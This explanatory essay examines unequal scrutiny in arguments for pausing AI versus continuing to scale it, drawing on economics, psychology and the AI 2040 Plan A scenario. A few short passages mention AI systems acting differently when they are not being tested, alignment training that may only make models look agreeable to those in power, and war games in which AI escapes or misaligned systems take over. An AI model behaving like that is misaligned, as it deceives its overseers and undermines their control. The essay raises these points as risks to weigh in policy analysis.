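# Unequal scrutiny in the arguments for pausing AI and for continuing to scale it

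## The dispute over pausing AI and the comparison it turns on

An AI pause is a halt to training AI models beyond a given limit, either for a set time or until some condition is met. Campaigners have asked for one since 2023 because they believe developers are making AI systems more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them. Their opponents favour continued scaling, which means building more capable models without a binding limit on pace. Some opponents think the danger is small, while others think AI might destroy the world but expect a pause to make that more likely. Proposals for pacing fall between these positions and would slow the growth of AI capability without stopping it.

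Nobody can observe the results of pausing AI or continuing to scale it in advance, so the dispute depends on comparing imagined futures. A writer can imagine either option in an idealized scenario, where institutions work and actors keep their word, or in a realistic scenario, which includes the likely failures, drawbacks and rule-breaking. This gives four possible scenarios to compare.

| | Idealized scenario | Realistic scenario |
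|---|---|---|
| Pause | ● Every leading developer stops, and inspectors can confirm it. Researchers use the time well. The halt ends when the safety work is done. | ○ Some countries stay out. Labs exploit loopholes, unused chips pile up, and politics decides when the halt ends. |
| Continued scaling | ○ Developers test each model thoroughly, fix what they find, and hold back any model that looks dangerous. | ● Developers cut corners to stay ahead of one another, and faulty models reach the public before anyone understands the faults. |

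Advocates of a pause tend to compare a successful pause to the race as it is (the cells marked ●). Advocates of continued scaling tend to compare successful scaling to a pause as governments would actually run it (the cells marked ○). Both comparisons run diagonally across the table, so they change both the policy and how well people carry it out. This error is called asymmetric scrutiny, which means holding one option to a stricter test than its rival without a reason for the difference. The fair comparisons stay within a column. Comparing the ideal versions helps in deciding what to aim for, and comparing the realistic ones helps in choosing between the options with the governments and companies that exist.

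A diagonal comparison does little to settle whether pausing or scaling is better in practice. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 90% with an idealized pause, 85% with idealized scaling, 40% with a realistic pause and 50% with realistic scaling. The pause advocate can correctly say that an idealized pause is better than realistic scaling (90% against 50%), and the scaling advocate can correctly say that idealized scaling is better than a realistic pause (85% against 40%). If the two realistic figures were swapped, a realistic pause would be better than realistic scaling, but both advocates' claims would still be true (90% against 40%, and 85% against 50%). The same thing happens whenever both idealized scenarios are better than both realistic ones, which is nearly always, since that is more or less what idealizing means.

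### The basic terms

Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, and the chips that supply it. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, using a huge quantity of data, until the model performs well. Running a model means using it after training, as when a chatbot answers a question. A halt to training therefore leaves existing products in use. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, called for a pause in 2023. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), it clarified that it wanted to stop the training of models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, and did not object to AI research in general or to systems already on the market.

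A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Regulators cannot measure a model's capability before it exists, so pause proposals often rely on a compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of operations a developer may use to train one model. Thresholds go out of date because algorithmic progress (improvements in method that reduce the compute needed for a given capability) lets developers train increasingly capable models under the same limit.

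Two other terms come up constantly in this dispute. Compute overhang is computing power that accumulates during a pause without being used for training, and that could sharply speed up progress when the pause ends. People mainly cite overhang to argue against pausing. Racing is developing AI faster, or less carefully, than one would if rivals were not doing the same. Pause advocates blame racing for recklessness, while their opponents warn that whoever pauses will lose the race.

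### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 call

The modern dispute began on 22 March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has since gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, and developers would help policymakers set up regulators, liability rules and a way to track large pools of compute.

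The letter is also an early example of comparing a realistic picture of scaling with an idealized pause. It describes the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" and calls for a pause that is "public and verifiable" and includes all key actors. It allows for reluctant labs by asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs do not act quickly, but it does not consider a pause that some labs or countries ignore.

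That September Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted an online debate on pausing among people who all thought AI dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023) summarized the results in *Pause For Thought*. The debaters roughly agreed that a successful pause would have to ban models above something like GPT-4's training compute, monitor high-performance chips at home, and block exports of those chips to countries that stayed out. They disagreed about whether this could work, whether it would do good if it did, and when to start and end it. Nobody would defend a six-month pause, though many of them had signed the letter. Most people thought companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway.

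Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the fullest case against a pause, listing the ways it would go wrong in practice. Illegal labs would rent hardware abroad, the least cautious researchers would move to (or work remotely for) labs in countries without a pause, legal labs would exploit the definition of a "frontier" model, and the question of when to lift the pause would turn into a culture war. Belrose was much more hopeful about scaling, and took developers' success in making language models behave as a sign that alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend) was going fairly well. Other participants answered that such training might only produce models that act nicely towards the people who have power over them, and Alexander recorded that question as unresolved. Belrose's view of scaling was simply a forecast if the hope behind it was well founded, but if it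 was not, Belrose had compared a realistic pause with an idealized version of scaling.

Three years later the heads of the companies themselves asked for a slowdown. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access to each frontier company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all publicly backed the idea (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). None of this amounted to a pause. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called pausing "both infeasible and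 undesirable".

### The kinds of pause

Many people who argue about "a pause" are picturing different policies. David Manheim, who argued for an international agreement in the 2023 debate, thought afterward that many opponents had attacked policies that supporters did not have in mind. Alexander sorted the proposals into five groups.

- A simple pause stops training for six months or so and then ends. Alexander thought this could easily be counterproductive. Chips would go on improving, so one sudden jump at the end might replace half a year of gradual progress, and the companies most likely to comply would be the ones that cared most about safety.
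- A surgical pause comes just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers have the most informative models to study, and lasts no longer than the lead over less careful rivals. With China two years behind, the West would pause for a shade under two years. In theory the single leading lab could do this alone. The trouble is that nobody may know when danger is close, or how long the lead is.
- A regulatory pause lasts until governments have built an agency to examine frontier models, somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration examines medicines. Its inspectors might test whether a model can hack computers or spread copies of itself. Alexander expected such an agency to err towards blocking too much, which is a poor bargain if the worst that AI can do is send spam and a tolerable one if AI might kill everybody.
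- A total stop is for people who expect AI systems to deceive the inspectors, or to be dangerous even inside the test. Alexander could imagine it buying a few decades. Countries outside the agreement would keep working, and better methods and cheaper chips would eventually let someone train a cutting-edge model on a laptop, at which point governments would have to restrict ordinary computers or give up.
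- No pause means carrying on at the current rate, because alignment is going well, or because a pause would create an overhang or hand the lead to China.

Holly Elmore, who was organizing protests for a pause at the time, objected that this scheme borrowed too much from the pause's opponents. Elmore said most people campaigning for a pause want a long one, during which alignment research might succeed, regulators might put effective rules in place, or humanity would at least survive if alignment proved impossible. If so, there is little difference between a simple and a regulatory pause, and several objections to the six-month version no longer apply.

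### Positions at the end of 2026

The debate has since moved on from six-month pauses, and five positions now cover most of it.

In a 2025 statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, with 134,015 signatures, supporters of an indefinite halt called for a ban on developing superintelligence, roughly AI that exceeds human cognitive ability. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced systems until a new federal department has written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison and that the bill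 was unlikely to pass Congress.

A verified international pause would bind several governments at once and require a way to check that each was keeping the agreement. The chip monitoring and export bans discussed in the 2023 debate are part of this kind of pause. Alexander argued that the common objection that China would never agree is no reason not to negotiate, because a government can wait to sign until enough others have joined.

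Pacing has the most support inside the companies. In July 2026, two months before their chief executives spoke up, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They worried that AI systems would soon be doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, known as recursive self-improvement, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for the slowdown itself. The September proposals went further and called for limits. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the international proposals in order of difficulty, from a ban on uses such as making biological weapons, through testing before release, to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

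Voluntary company restraint leaves the decision with the developers. Its main document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described a one-page pact that President Trump called "morally binding". Under it, the companies continue development and police themselves with the help of outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Amodei signed it too and called it only "a start", so one person can hold both this position and the pacing position. Firms may not hold back when they cannot be sure that competitors will, a doubt that Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, raised on the day of Amodei's essay.

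Accelerationists, at the far end of the dispute, favor full speed because they think faster AI development is better, or that slowing it does more harm than good. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, made the second argument in September 2026, saying that if American companies slow down, adversaries without the same qualms will catch up. Amodei partly agrees, conceding in a passage Berkowitz quoted that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. The two disagree about whether that lead leaves any room to slow down.

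### Same danger, opposite policies

Manheim also concluded from the 2023 debate that the vast majority of the differences were "predictive, rather than about values". Alexander's position illustrates this. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without AI would end up dead or in steep decline within a century at over 50%. He was still willing to try a surgical or regulatory pause, even though those estimates alone might seem to favour full speed, because he expected a short and carefully designed pause to greatly improve the odds of AI going well while adding little to the risk of decline. Someone who agreed with both estimates but expected the pause to go as Belrose described would oppose it.

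So choosing a policy requires more than an estimate of the danger. It depends on predictions about how each policy would go: whether anyone could enforce it, how much overhang would build up, what rivals would do in the meantime, and whether people would use the extra time to make AI safer. These predictions are also where people can most easily be strict with one option and lenient with the other without noticing.

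Matthew Barnett, another of the 2023 debaters, accused Alexander of that. Barnett feared that a pause could harden into an indefinite global ban, which governments would run sloppily and at great cost. Alexander thought it silly to worry about a world dictatorship enforcing such a ban, but took seriously a forecast in which totalitarianism, mob rule and falling birth rates wreck a world without AI. Barnett found the two forecasts about equally wild and saw little sense in crediting one while dismissing the other. Alexander replied that governments can have the legal power to do something and still be very unlikely to do it. The US could lawfully tax the middle class at 99%, for example, but most people would be surprised if it did. He conceded that governments often come close to banning things just by making them annoying, and answered "maybe" to whether that could hold AI back for decades.

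## How to tell unequal scrutiny from a justified difference in standards

If Alexander was right that one of the two forecasts was far less likely, it was not unfair to treat them differently. People often have good reasons for holding claims to different standards, so a difference alone does not show asymmetric scrutiny. Showing it also requires a way to tell good reasons from bad ones. Economists were debating how to do this long before anyone proposed pausing AI.

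### The nirvana approach

In *Information and Efficiency*, the economist Harold Demsetz (1969) criticized other economists for comparing an existing arrangement with "an ideal norm" and calling it inefficient when it fell short. He called this the nirvana approach and proposed comparing real arrangements with each other instead, which he called the comparative institution approach. In a passage that the blog Conversable Economist (2021) quotes, he wrote that an ideal can still help if the analyst measures every practical option against it and picks the one that falls least short.

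Demsetz was criticizing Kenneth Arrow. In *Allocation of Resources for Invention*, a chapter from 1962, Arrow argued that private firms invest too little in invention because it is risky, and that the government or some other body not seeking profit would have to finance it. Demsetz found three fallacies in this argument.

- The grass is always greener: Arrow had examined the market and found it wanting, but that could not show that government would do better. Hester Peirce, a commissioner at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, illustrated the mistake in a 2019 speech, the SEC's *Alligators in Nirvana*, with a story from the economist George Stigler. The judge of an opera competition hears the first singer make some mistakes and gives the prize to the second without listening to her.
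- The free lunch: Arrow observed that real economies lack markets in "commodity-options", contracts to deliver goods only if some stated event happens, which would let inventors pass their risks to other people. Demsetz replied that such markets cost money to run. If they cost more than they are worth, their absence is no sign of waste.
- People could be different: insured people take less care, so insurers refuse to cover some risks. Demsetz saw this carelessness as a cost like any other, and pointed out that nobody calls mining inefficient because some iron ore is too expensive to dig up. An economist who calls the insurance market inefficient on these grounds is imagining more careful people.

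According to the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account from a free-market think tank, Demsetz went on to compare markets with government, and argued that officials dislike risk as much as businesspeople do and especially fear losing office. He did not conclude that markets always win, and he was willing to recommend some changes. In a passage that Farmer Hayek's *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015) quotes, he was confident about abolishing legal monopolies, because a government can do that and the competition that follows is fairly predictable.

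Either side of the AI dispute can commit any of the three fallacies. Listing the ways labs cut corners or officials bungle regulations does not show that the alternative would go better. Inspecting data centres to enforce a pause takes time and money, as does testing each model for months before releasing it. A pause that depends on politicians being patient is open to doubt for the same reason as scaling that depends on executives giving up a lead.

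Knowing about the error does not seem to protect people much from making it. Cole (2013), in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, argues that Demsetz had made it himself two years earlier, in an article on why societies move from common to private property. Demsetz discussed the costs of getting a community to agree on rules for shared land, including the problem of holdouts, but never estimated the cost of converting the land to private ownership. Cole claims only that the analysis could not show private ownership to be better, and allows that it might be. He also quotes the economist Ronald Coase, who thought economists would make no progress until they saw that they were choosing between "social arrangements which are all more or less failures".

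### Zhang's application to AI regulation

In *Nirvana AI Governance*, Zhang (2025) finds all three fallacies in proposals for regulating AI. Some people want humans to oversee AI because machines are unreliable, without checking whether humans are more reliable. Chinese rules from 2023 list so many forbidden outputs that, in Zhang's view, chatbots will refuse a great many harmless requests, a drawback the drafters ignored. And some regulators want AI systems to explain their decisions more fully than any human decision-maker can. Zhang's objection to this last demand is a good one, and it comes from the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who called the demand a double standard.

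The paper is much weaker where it compares governments with companies. Zhang says governments lack technical expertise, handle information poorly and respond slowly, and cites work by Neel Guha and colleagues on how hard it is to make licensing and audits work. But Zhang also says that companies facing enough market pressure will make their systems safer "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". The only support Zhang gives for this is Zhang's own earlier article arguing that market competition can work better than government regulation of chatbots. Zhang mentions the profit motive only as something supporters of regulation point to, and never discusses how self-regulation might fail.

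Zhang hedges a little, saying that self-regulation "sometimes proves effective", especially when users can see the improvement and want it. But much of the pause dispute is about problems users mostly cannot detect, such as a chatbot that would help somebody make a pathogen or that behaves differently when nobody is testing it. Users therefore put less pressure on companies to fix these problems than to fix rudeness, which they can notice. By Demsetz's standard, Zhang has shown that regulators might do badly but still needs to show that companies would do better.

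Zhang's example of Google's Gemini has a similar gap. Gemini produced pictures of black Vikings and a woman as pope after developers had adjusted it to be more inclusive, which shows that people can make a model worse. To learn whether they usually do, Zhang would have to look at models that nobody had adjusted. Zhang also recommends comparing AI with the real world, where people live well enough alongside all sorts of risks. That seems fair for biased or careless chatbot answers, but when the risk is human extinction, it assumes that people can live with it, which is the point in dispute.

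Zhang says the paper does not challenge the conclusion of any particular proposal, and ends by advising policymakers to weigh the strengths and weaknesses of both the status quo and its replacement. This is good advice, but the paper does not apply it to self-regulation.

### What the experiments found

The psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper studied the same habit in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979). They recruited 48 students, half of them for the death penalty and half against it. Each student read about two made-up studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they do not. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The researchers swapped the findings for half the students, so that each method supported deterrence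 in one group and contradicted it in the other.

The students then rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, from −8 to +8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study on their side 1.5 on average and the opposing one −1.6. Opponents gave −0.3 to the study on their side and −2.1 to the other. Each method had been paired equally often with each result, so the methods could not explain the difference. Both groups also said their views had become stronger, although they had read the same mixed evidence.

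In *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006), Charles Taber and Milton Lodge ran two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 students. Although the students were asked to put their feelings aside and judge the arguments fairly, they rated arguments on their own side as stronger. They also spent longer reading the opposing arguments, largely to think of objections. These habits were strongest among the students who knew the most about politics, so the experts who debate AI may be prone to them too.

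In later work, the finding that people grade opposing evidence more harshly looks fairly solid, but the finding that their views harden after reading the evidence looks doubtful. Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993), in *The Attitude Polarization Phenomenon*, again found harsher grading. People also reported that their views had hardened, but the researchers found much less hardening when they compared attitudes before and after the reading. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments, one of them on the death penalty, and found that people on both sides tended to move slightly towards whatever evidence they had read.

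It can also be rational to trust a study less because it contradicts what you already believe. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty does not deter murder and believes that 80% of studies are sound, where a sound study always gets the right answer and an unsound one is right half the time. By Bayes' rule, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, a study that agrees with the reader has an 88% chance of being sound, while one that disagrees has only a 44% chance.

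But the reader should also learn something from the opposing study. After reading it alone, the reader's confidence should drop from 90% to 50%. After one study on each side, it should return to exactly 90%, so in this example the reader has no good reason to end up surer than before. *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* (Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp, 2014) shows that in other cases, two reasonable people can read the same evidence and move further apart if they began with different background assumptions.

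Lord, Ross and Lepper anticipated this objection. They agreed that a physicist should distrust a new instrument that gets the speed of light wrong. They argued that the students went wrong by counting evidence as further support for the same beliefs they had used to grade it. A writer on AI who expects governments to fail can reasonably be slow to believe a story about a government succeeding, but should not then treat the lack of believable success stories as new evidence that governments fail.

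In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Elizabeth Preston repeated the death penalty experiment with different instructions. Telling people to be fair and unbiased made little difference. The bias mostly went away when the researchers told people to ask, at each step, whether they would have given the same rating if the study had found the opposite.

### Three related tools

Alexander's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) addresses a version of this question. An isolated demand for rigor is a strict standard that someone applies only where it suits them. Alexander imagines the philosopher Heraclitus, who held that nothing stays the same, as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Heraclitus tells the ranchers that the cow they bought no longer exists, so nobody owns this one, yet he expects the bank to keep track of whose deposit is whose.

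In one hypothetical example, a "Science Czar" rejects a study supporting the minimum wage because its statistical threshold was too loose. The economists come back five years later with a stricter study, and the czar asks for a randomized trial. They manage to run one, and the czar raises concerns about unpublished results. Then somebody finds a statistically insignificant trend against the minimum wage in six restaurants in Ohio, and the czar declares the matter closed. The earlier demands were all reasonable, and the unequal scrutiny becomes clear only when the czar accepts much weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion.

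Someone in the AI dispute might dismiss extinction as speculation while counting on AI to cure cancer, or demand proof that a model is safe while assuming that a treaty would hold. Alexander's tool exposes the inconsistency but does not show which standard was right, because the czar could become consistent by being strict about everything or lenient about everything.

In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) examine a different bias, an unjustified preference for the way things already are. They cite a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of customers with reliable service chose to keep it, as did about 58% of those with cheaper, less reliable service. Fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other group had.

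Their test works on anything that can go up or down by degrees. Someone who thinks that both increasing and decreasing it would be bad needs to explain why the current level happens to be about the best available, since most possible levels are not. Sometimes there is a good explanation. The change itself might cost too much, as with the US switching to metric units, or it might risk a large loss for a small gain.

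Applying the test to AI means asking people who oppose slowing down whether they would like to speed up. If not, they should explain why the present pace is about right, given that investment, chip supply and competition set it, not anyone's judgment about safety. Accelerationists pass the test, and so do campaigners who want a ban, so passing it does not show that a position is right. Bostrom and Ord warn that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, so it is more useful for judging proposals to pace AI than for judging a complete halt.

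They add a "double reversal" for people who oppose change in both directions. Suppose a breakthrough in chipmaking suddenly doubled the pace of AI, and governments imposed limits to bring it back to today's pace. Someone who would keep the limits after the effect of the breakthrough wore off has a reason to want them now, because in both cases AI would advance more slowly than it does today. Similarly, if governments used subsidies to offset a chip shortage, someone who would keep the subsidies after the shortage ended has a reason to want faster AI now.

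David Manheim's *Safe Stasis Fallacy* describes a mistake that supporters of a pause are more likely to make, which is to assume that society will stop changing if technology does. Manheim, who credits the idea to Lewis Anslow, gives the example of the campaign against nuclear power. The campaigners did not want more coal, but demand for electricity kept growing and coal replaced the missing reactors. Similarly, halting AI development would not stop people from using existing models to spread disinformation or automate jobs.

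Manheim calls the choice "a risk-risk tradeoff" and thinks the balance is debatable; he does not conclude that stopping is worse. This is consistent with his argument for an international agreement in the 2023 debate. When a commenter compared pausing technology to holding back the tide, Manheim answered that public pressure seemed to have held back nuclear power. Supporters of scaling can make the opposite mistake and assume that faster progress will bring the usual benefits of technology without changing the usual risks.

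### Five questions to ask of any argument

These tools, together with Demsetz's fallacies, suggest some questions a reader can put to an essay, a bill or an open letter.

1. Does the author describe both options as they would probably go, or both as they would ideally go? One warning sign is that the rejected option has a list of failures and the preferred one has only a list of goals.
2. Does the same objection apply to the option the author prefers? If labs would cheat during a pause, they might also cheat on the safety tests that careful scaling relies on. If nobody can trust labs to test their own models, it is hard to see why anyone would trust them to report their own compute.
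3. Does the author assume the same political will on both sides? Some arguments need governments that can enforce a worldwide treaty but cannot pass ordinary safety laws. Others need governments too clumsy to run a pause but nimble enough to manage whatever powerful AI does to society.
4. Does the author count the cost of setting up the preferred option and keeping it going? This is the step Demsetz missed in his article on property.
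5. Would the author accept evidence of this quality if it pointed the other way? A single historical analogy or a single survey should count for about as much on one side as on the other.

A bad answer to one of these questions is a reason to look for an explanation, and sometimes the author has a good one.

### When unequal standards are justified

The best-known justification is unequal stakes. Suppose a pause has some cost C whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. Continued scaling has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with cost L, and the pause would remove a fraction f of that probability. On these assumptions the pause is worth its cost when

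p × f × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (f × L).

If the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as the pause, and the pause would certainly prevent it (f = 1), a 1% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify pausing. That is a much lower standard of proof than most people would want for an ordinary factual claim. If the pause would remove only a tenth of the danger, the required chance rises to 10%. If the pause would do nothing or make things worse, no chance of catastrophe, however high, would justify it.

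High stakes therefore justify acting on weaker evidence that AI is dangerous, but not on weaker evidence that a pause would work. In the formula, halving f weakens the case for a pause exactly as much as halving p. C is also open to dispute, because someone who expects AI to cure most diseases, or expects a pause to become permanent, will say that the stakes are closer to equal than campaigners think.

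Irreversibility is a related reason to apply different standards. A government can lift a pause it regrets, but nobody can undo an extinction, so it seems sensible to ask for more evidence before taking the irreversible step. Waiting also gives people time to learn more. This argument is strong if pauses really are reversible, but that is a prediction about politics and needs evidence. Barnett worried that a pause might become a permanent ban. Even a temporary pause could do permanent harm, because people may die of curable diseases while it lasts and a country that falls behind a hostile rival may never catch up.

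Some differences in standards come from having better evidence about one option than the other. AI companies are competing now, so there is plenty of information about how they behave under competition, but nobody has ever paused frontier AI by treaty. An author can fairly be more definite about competition than about a pause. The range of possible results is wider for a pause, which doesn't mean that it will go well or badly. Belrose's optimism about scaling may also be justified if the evidence that alignment is going well is good enough.

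The difference between recommendations and predictions also matters. Advice to someone who has the power to follow it can describe the best thing to do, even if they are unlikely to follow it. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking is not predicting that the patient will stop, so it would be odd to object that most patients fail. The 2023 open letter was partly advice of this kind, since it was addressed to the labs.

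A doctor choosing between a diet and a drug needs to know how many patients stick to the diet. Similarly, a legislator deciding how to vote, or a voter deciding which campaign to support, needs to know what will happen if some labs and countries ignore the advice to pause. Supporters of scaling also make recommendations, such as that developers should test each model thoroughly before releasing it. It would be unfair to treat one side's recommendations as bad forecasts and the other side's as sensible advice.

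### Who bears the burden of proof

Both sides often skip the comparison by saying the other side has to prove its case. Campaigners for a pause say that whoever imposes a risk should show that it is acceptable. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, and they test it on volunteers, whereas AI developers may be endangering billions of people who never agreed to it. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, an influential version of the precautionary principle proposed by a group of scientists, lawyers and activists, put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity. The 2025 statement against superintelligence does the same.

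Supporters of scaling say that anyone who wants to restrict people should have to justify the restriction. The philosopher Max More made this part of his "proactionary principle" in the 2000s, in response to the precautionary principle. Bans are certain to take away people's freedom, to prevent harms that might never happen. The harm bans do is also easy to overlook, because nobody can point to the patients whom an uninvented drug would have saved. And governments do not always give up emergency powers when the emergency ends.

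Both principles are reasonable, and most people accept them in everyday life, but each applies to both pausing and scaling. A pause restricts researchers, but it also imposes risks on people who are waiting for cures or living under threat from a rival state. Scaling imposes risks, and it might also restrict people if governments respond to dangerous AI with surveillance and emergency laws. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar objection to the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that its strong forms forbid every course of action, including doing nothing, because every option carries risks.

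A burden of proof also works best when the default is clear. In a criminal trial, everyone agrees that the defendant goes free if the prosecution fails. The default is less clear for AI, because "the status quo" can mean the current state of affairs or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes. Bostrom and Ord built their double reversal around this ambiguity. If the default is the AI that exists today, developers are proposing a change and should have to justify it. If the default is the current rate of progress, campaigners for a pause are proposing the change.

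## How arguments for a pause idealize the pause

Anyone who campaigns for a pause eventually has to describe one. Most of the well-known texts, including the 2023 open letter, are too short to do so. The most detailed attempt is *AI 2040*, a long scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040* follows the course of action the group would recommend, which it calls Plan A.

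### Plan A step by step

In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the US election of 2028, and the new president has five options. Plan D is to do nothing and let the companies race. Plan C is to spend America's lead over China on safety, Plan B is to sabotage Chinese AI as well, and Plan S is to shut down AI development. The president chooses Plan A, which goes roughly as follows.

1. In 2029 the US and China agree to slow down. Each regulates its own companies but can see what the other's are doing, and most other major countries join within a year or two.
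2. Both countries halt new training for about six months while inspectors trace nearly all the world's AI chips and set up data centres that both sides can audit. Existing models go on serving customers.
3. Training resumes under a ceiling on capability, which the two countries raise together. Companies have to publish how they train their models. They also build their new data centres so that the rival country can destroy them, because otherwise a collapse of the deal would leave everyone racing with far more compute than before.
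4. In the mid-2030s the countries pause again, at AI systems about as capable as the best human experts. Companies keep these systems in guarded data centres and put huge numbers of them to work on alignment.
5. Around 2040, when experts are confident that the problem is solved, governments give aligned AI systems the final say over things like nuclear weapons, and work on superintelligence restarts.

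In the paper's forecast, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the plan, so the plan delays it by about a decade. Most of that decade is pacing, with two pauses. It would not feel slow, because the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2037.

### Which parts the authors stipulate

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A "a recommendation, not a prediction". In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo explained that a few central policies are advice and nearly everything else is a forecast of what would happen if governments took that advice. This is a legitimate way to write, but it can be hard to follow. Richard Ngo, who criticized drafts of the scenario, complained that readers cannot tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. Kokotajlo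 agreed that they could have been clearer.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the Plan A scenario, introduces it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He says that America in the scenario is wise "by narrative fiat" while its rivals "still have to behave in believable ways". The scenario therefore idealizes one government and tries to be realistic about the rest.

Part of Plan A's advantage over the other plans comes from giving it a more sensible American government. In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, the US refuses to let China check that it is keeping its side of a deal, so negotiations fail. In Plan A the US agrees to the checks. Defenders of Plan A could fairly answer that it recommends allowing the checks, so this difference is the policy itself. But that answer only justifies assuming a president who signs the deal, and the plan also needs later presidents and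 Congresses to keep making good decisions for the next eleven years. Plan A assumes that AI forecasters will by then be giving voters and politicians much better advice, an assumption Alexander cheerfully calls an "excuse".

According to the 80,000 Hours interview, Plan A's authors put the odds of governments adopting it, or something like it, at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt it. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, by the newsletter writer Friedman, reports odds of adoption of 3–15% from individual authors, and their estimate of a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. On Friedman's figures, the chance that governments adopt the plan and the agreement survives ten years without serious impairment is about 2–8%.

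Few campaigners publish numbers like these, and the numbers rule out the simplest criticism of the plan, that it was written without considering that a pause could fail. A low chance of adoption is no reason to stop recommending the plan, but the 48% matters a great deal to a president deciding whether to sign, because a president needs to know what a failed agreement would leave behind.

### The failures they planned for

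Kokotajlo's biggest worry is that regulators will approve a dangerous AI system, most likely in the first years of the deal. Publishing the research is meant to let outside scientists and rival companies point out what the developer missed. He says the problem is worse under the other plans for building superintelligence, where regulators know less or companies regulate themselves. This argument is fair because it applies the same objection to every option. He accepts that someone who is very afraid of regulators' mistakes should prefer Plan S.

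His second worry is that the deal breaks down, perhaps because of a war over Taiwan. The countries are then supposed to destroy each other's new data centres. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked what would happen if AI had become so important to the economy that nobody dared destroy them. Kokotajlo said this worried him too. He could imagine the US racing ahead based on a plausible safety argument while everyone else hoped for the best. He thought even that would be better than the present course, because the world would have had several more years to prepare.

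The scenario also includes a branch in which China cheats by running a secret AI project. The scenario gives the project less than a 10% chance of staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that cheating would not be worth trying. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog pointed out that this assumes the project has to win. If China's aim were to slow America down, it could sign the deal, cheat, fail to win, and still be better off.

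Some of their evidence comes from about 100 war games the group has run, in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. Most of the games start a few months before AI can do AI research by itself. Countries in these games quite often agree to shut everything down, but usually too late, after an AI system has escaped. About ten games instead started after the US and China had informally agreed to something like Plan A. These went much better on average, as might be expected, because they skipped the hardest step, getting the two countries to agree.

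The Plan A games that went badly are more informative. In about two of them, governments limited the compute used for AI without requiring anyone to publish research. Alignment research made little progress, a new American administration lifted the limits after a few years, and misaligned AI systems took over. In another game, alignment succeeded, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

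Ten games with invited players can't show how likely any of this is, but they are some evidence of how well the plan would hold up under a bad government. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who backs Plan A, thinks it is fairly robust to being carried out badly, as long as it keeps verification and very strong transparency. When Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo which part of the plan was least likely to happen, Kokotajlo said it was probably the transparency. The realistic version of Plan A may therefore be the one without transparency, which is the version that failed in the games.

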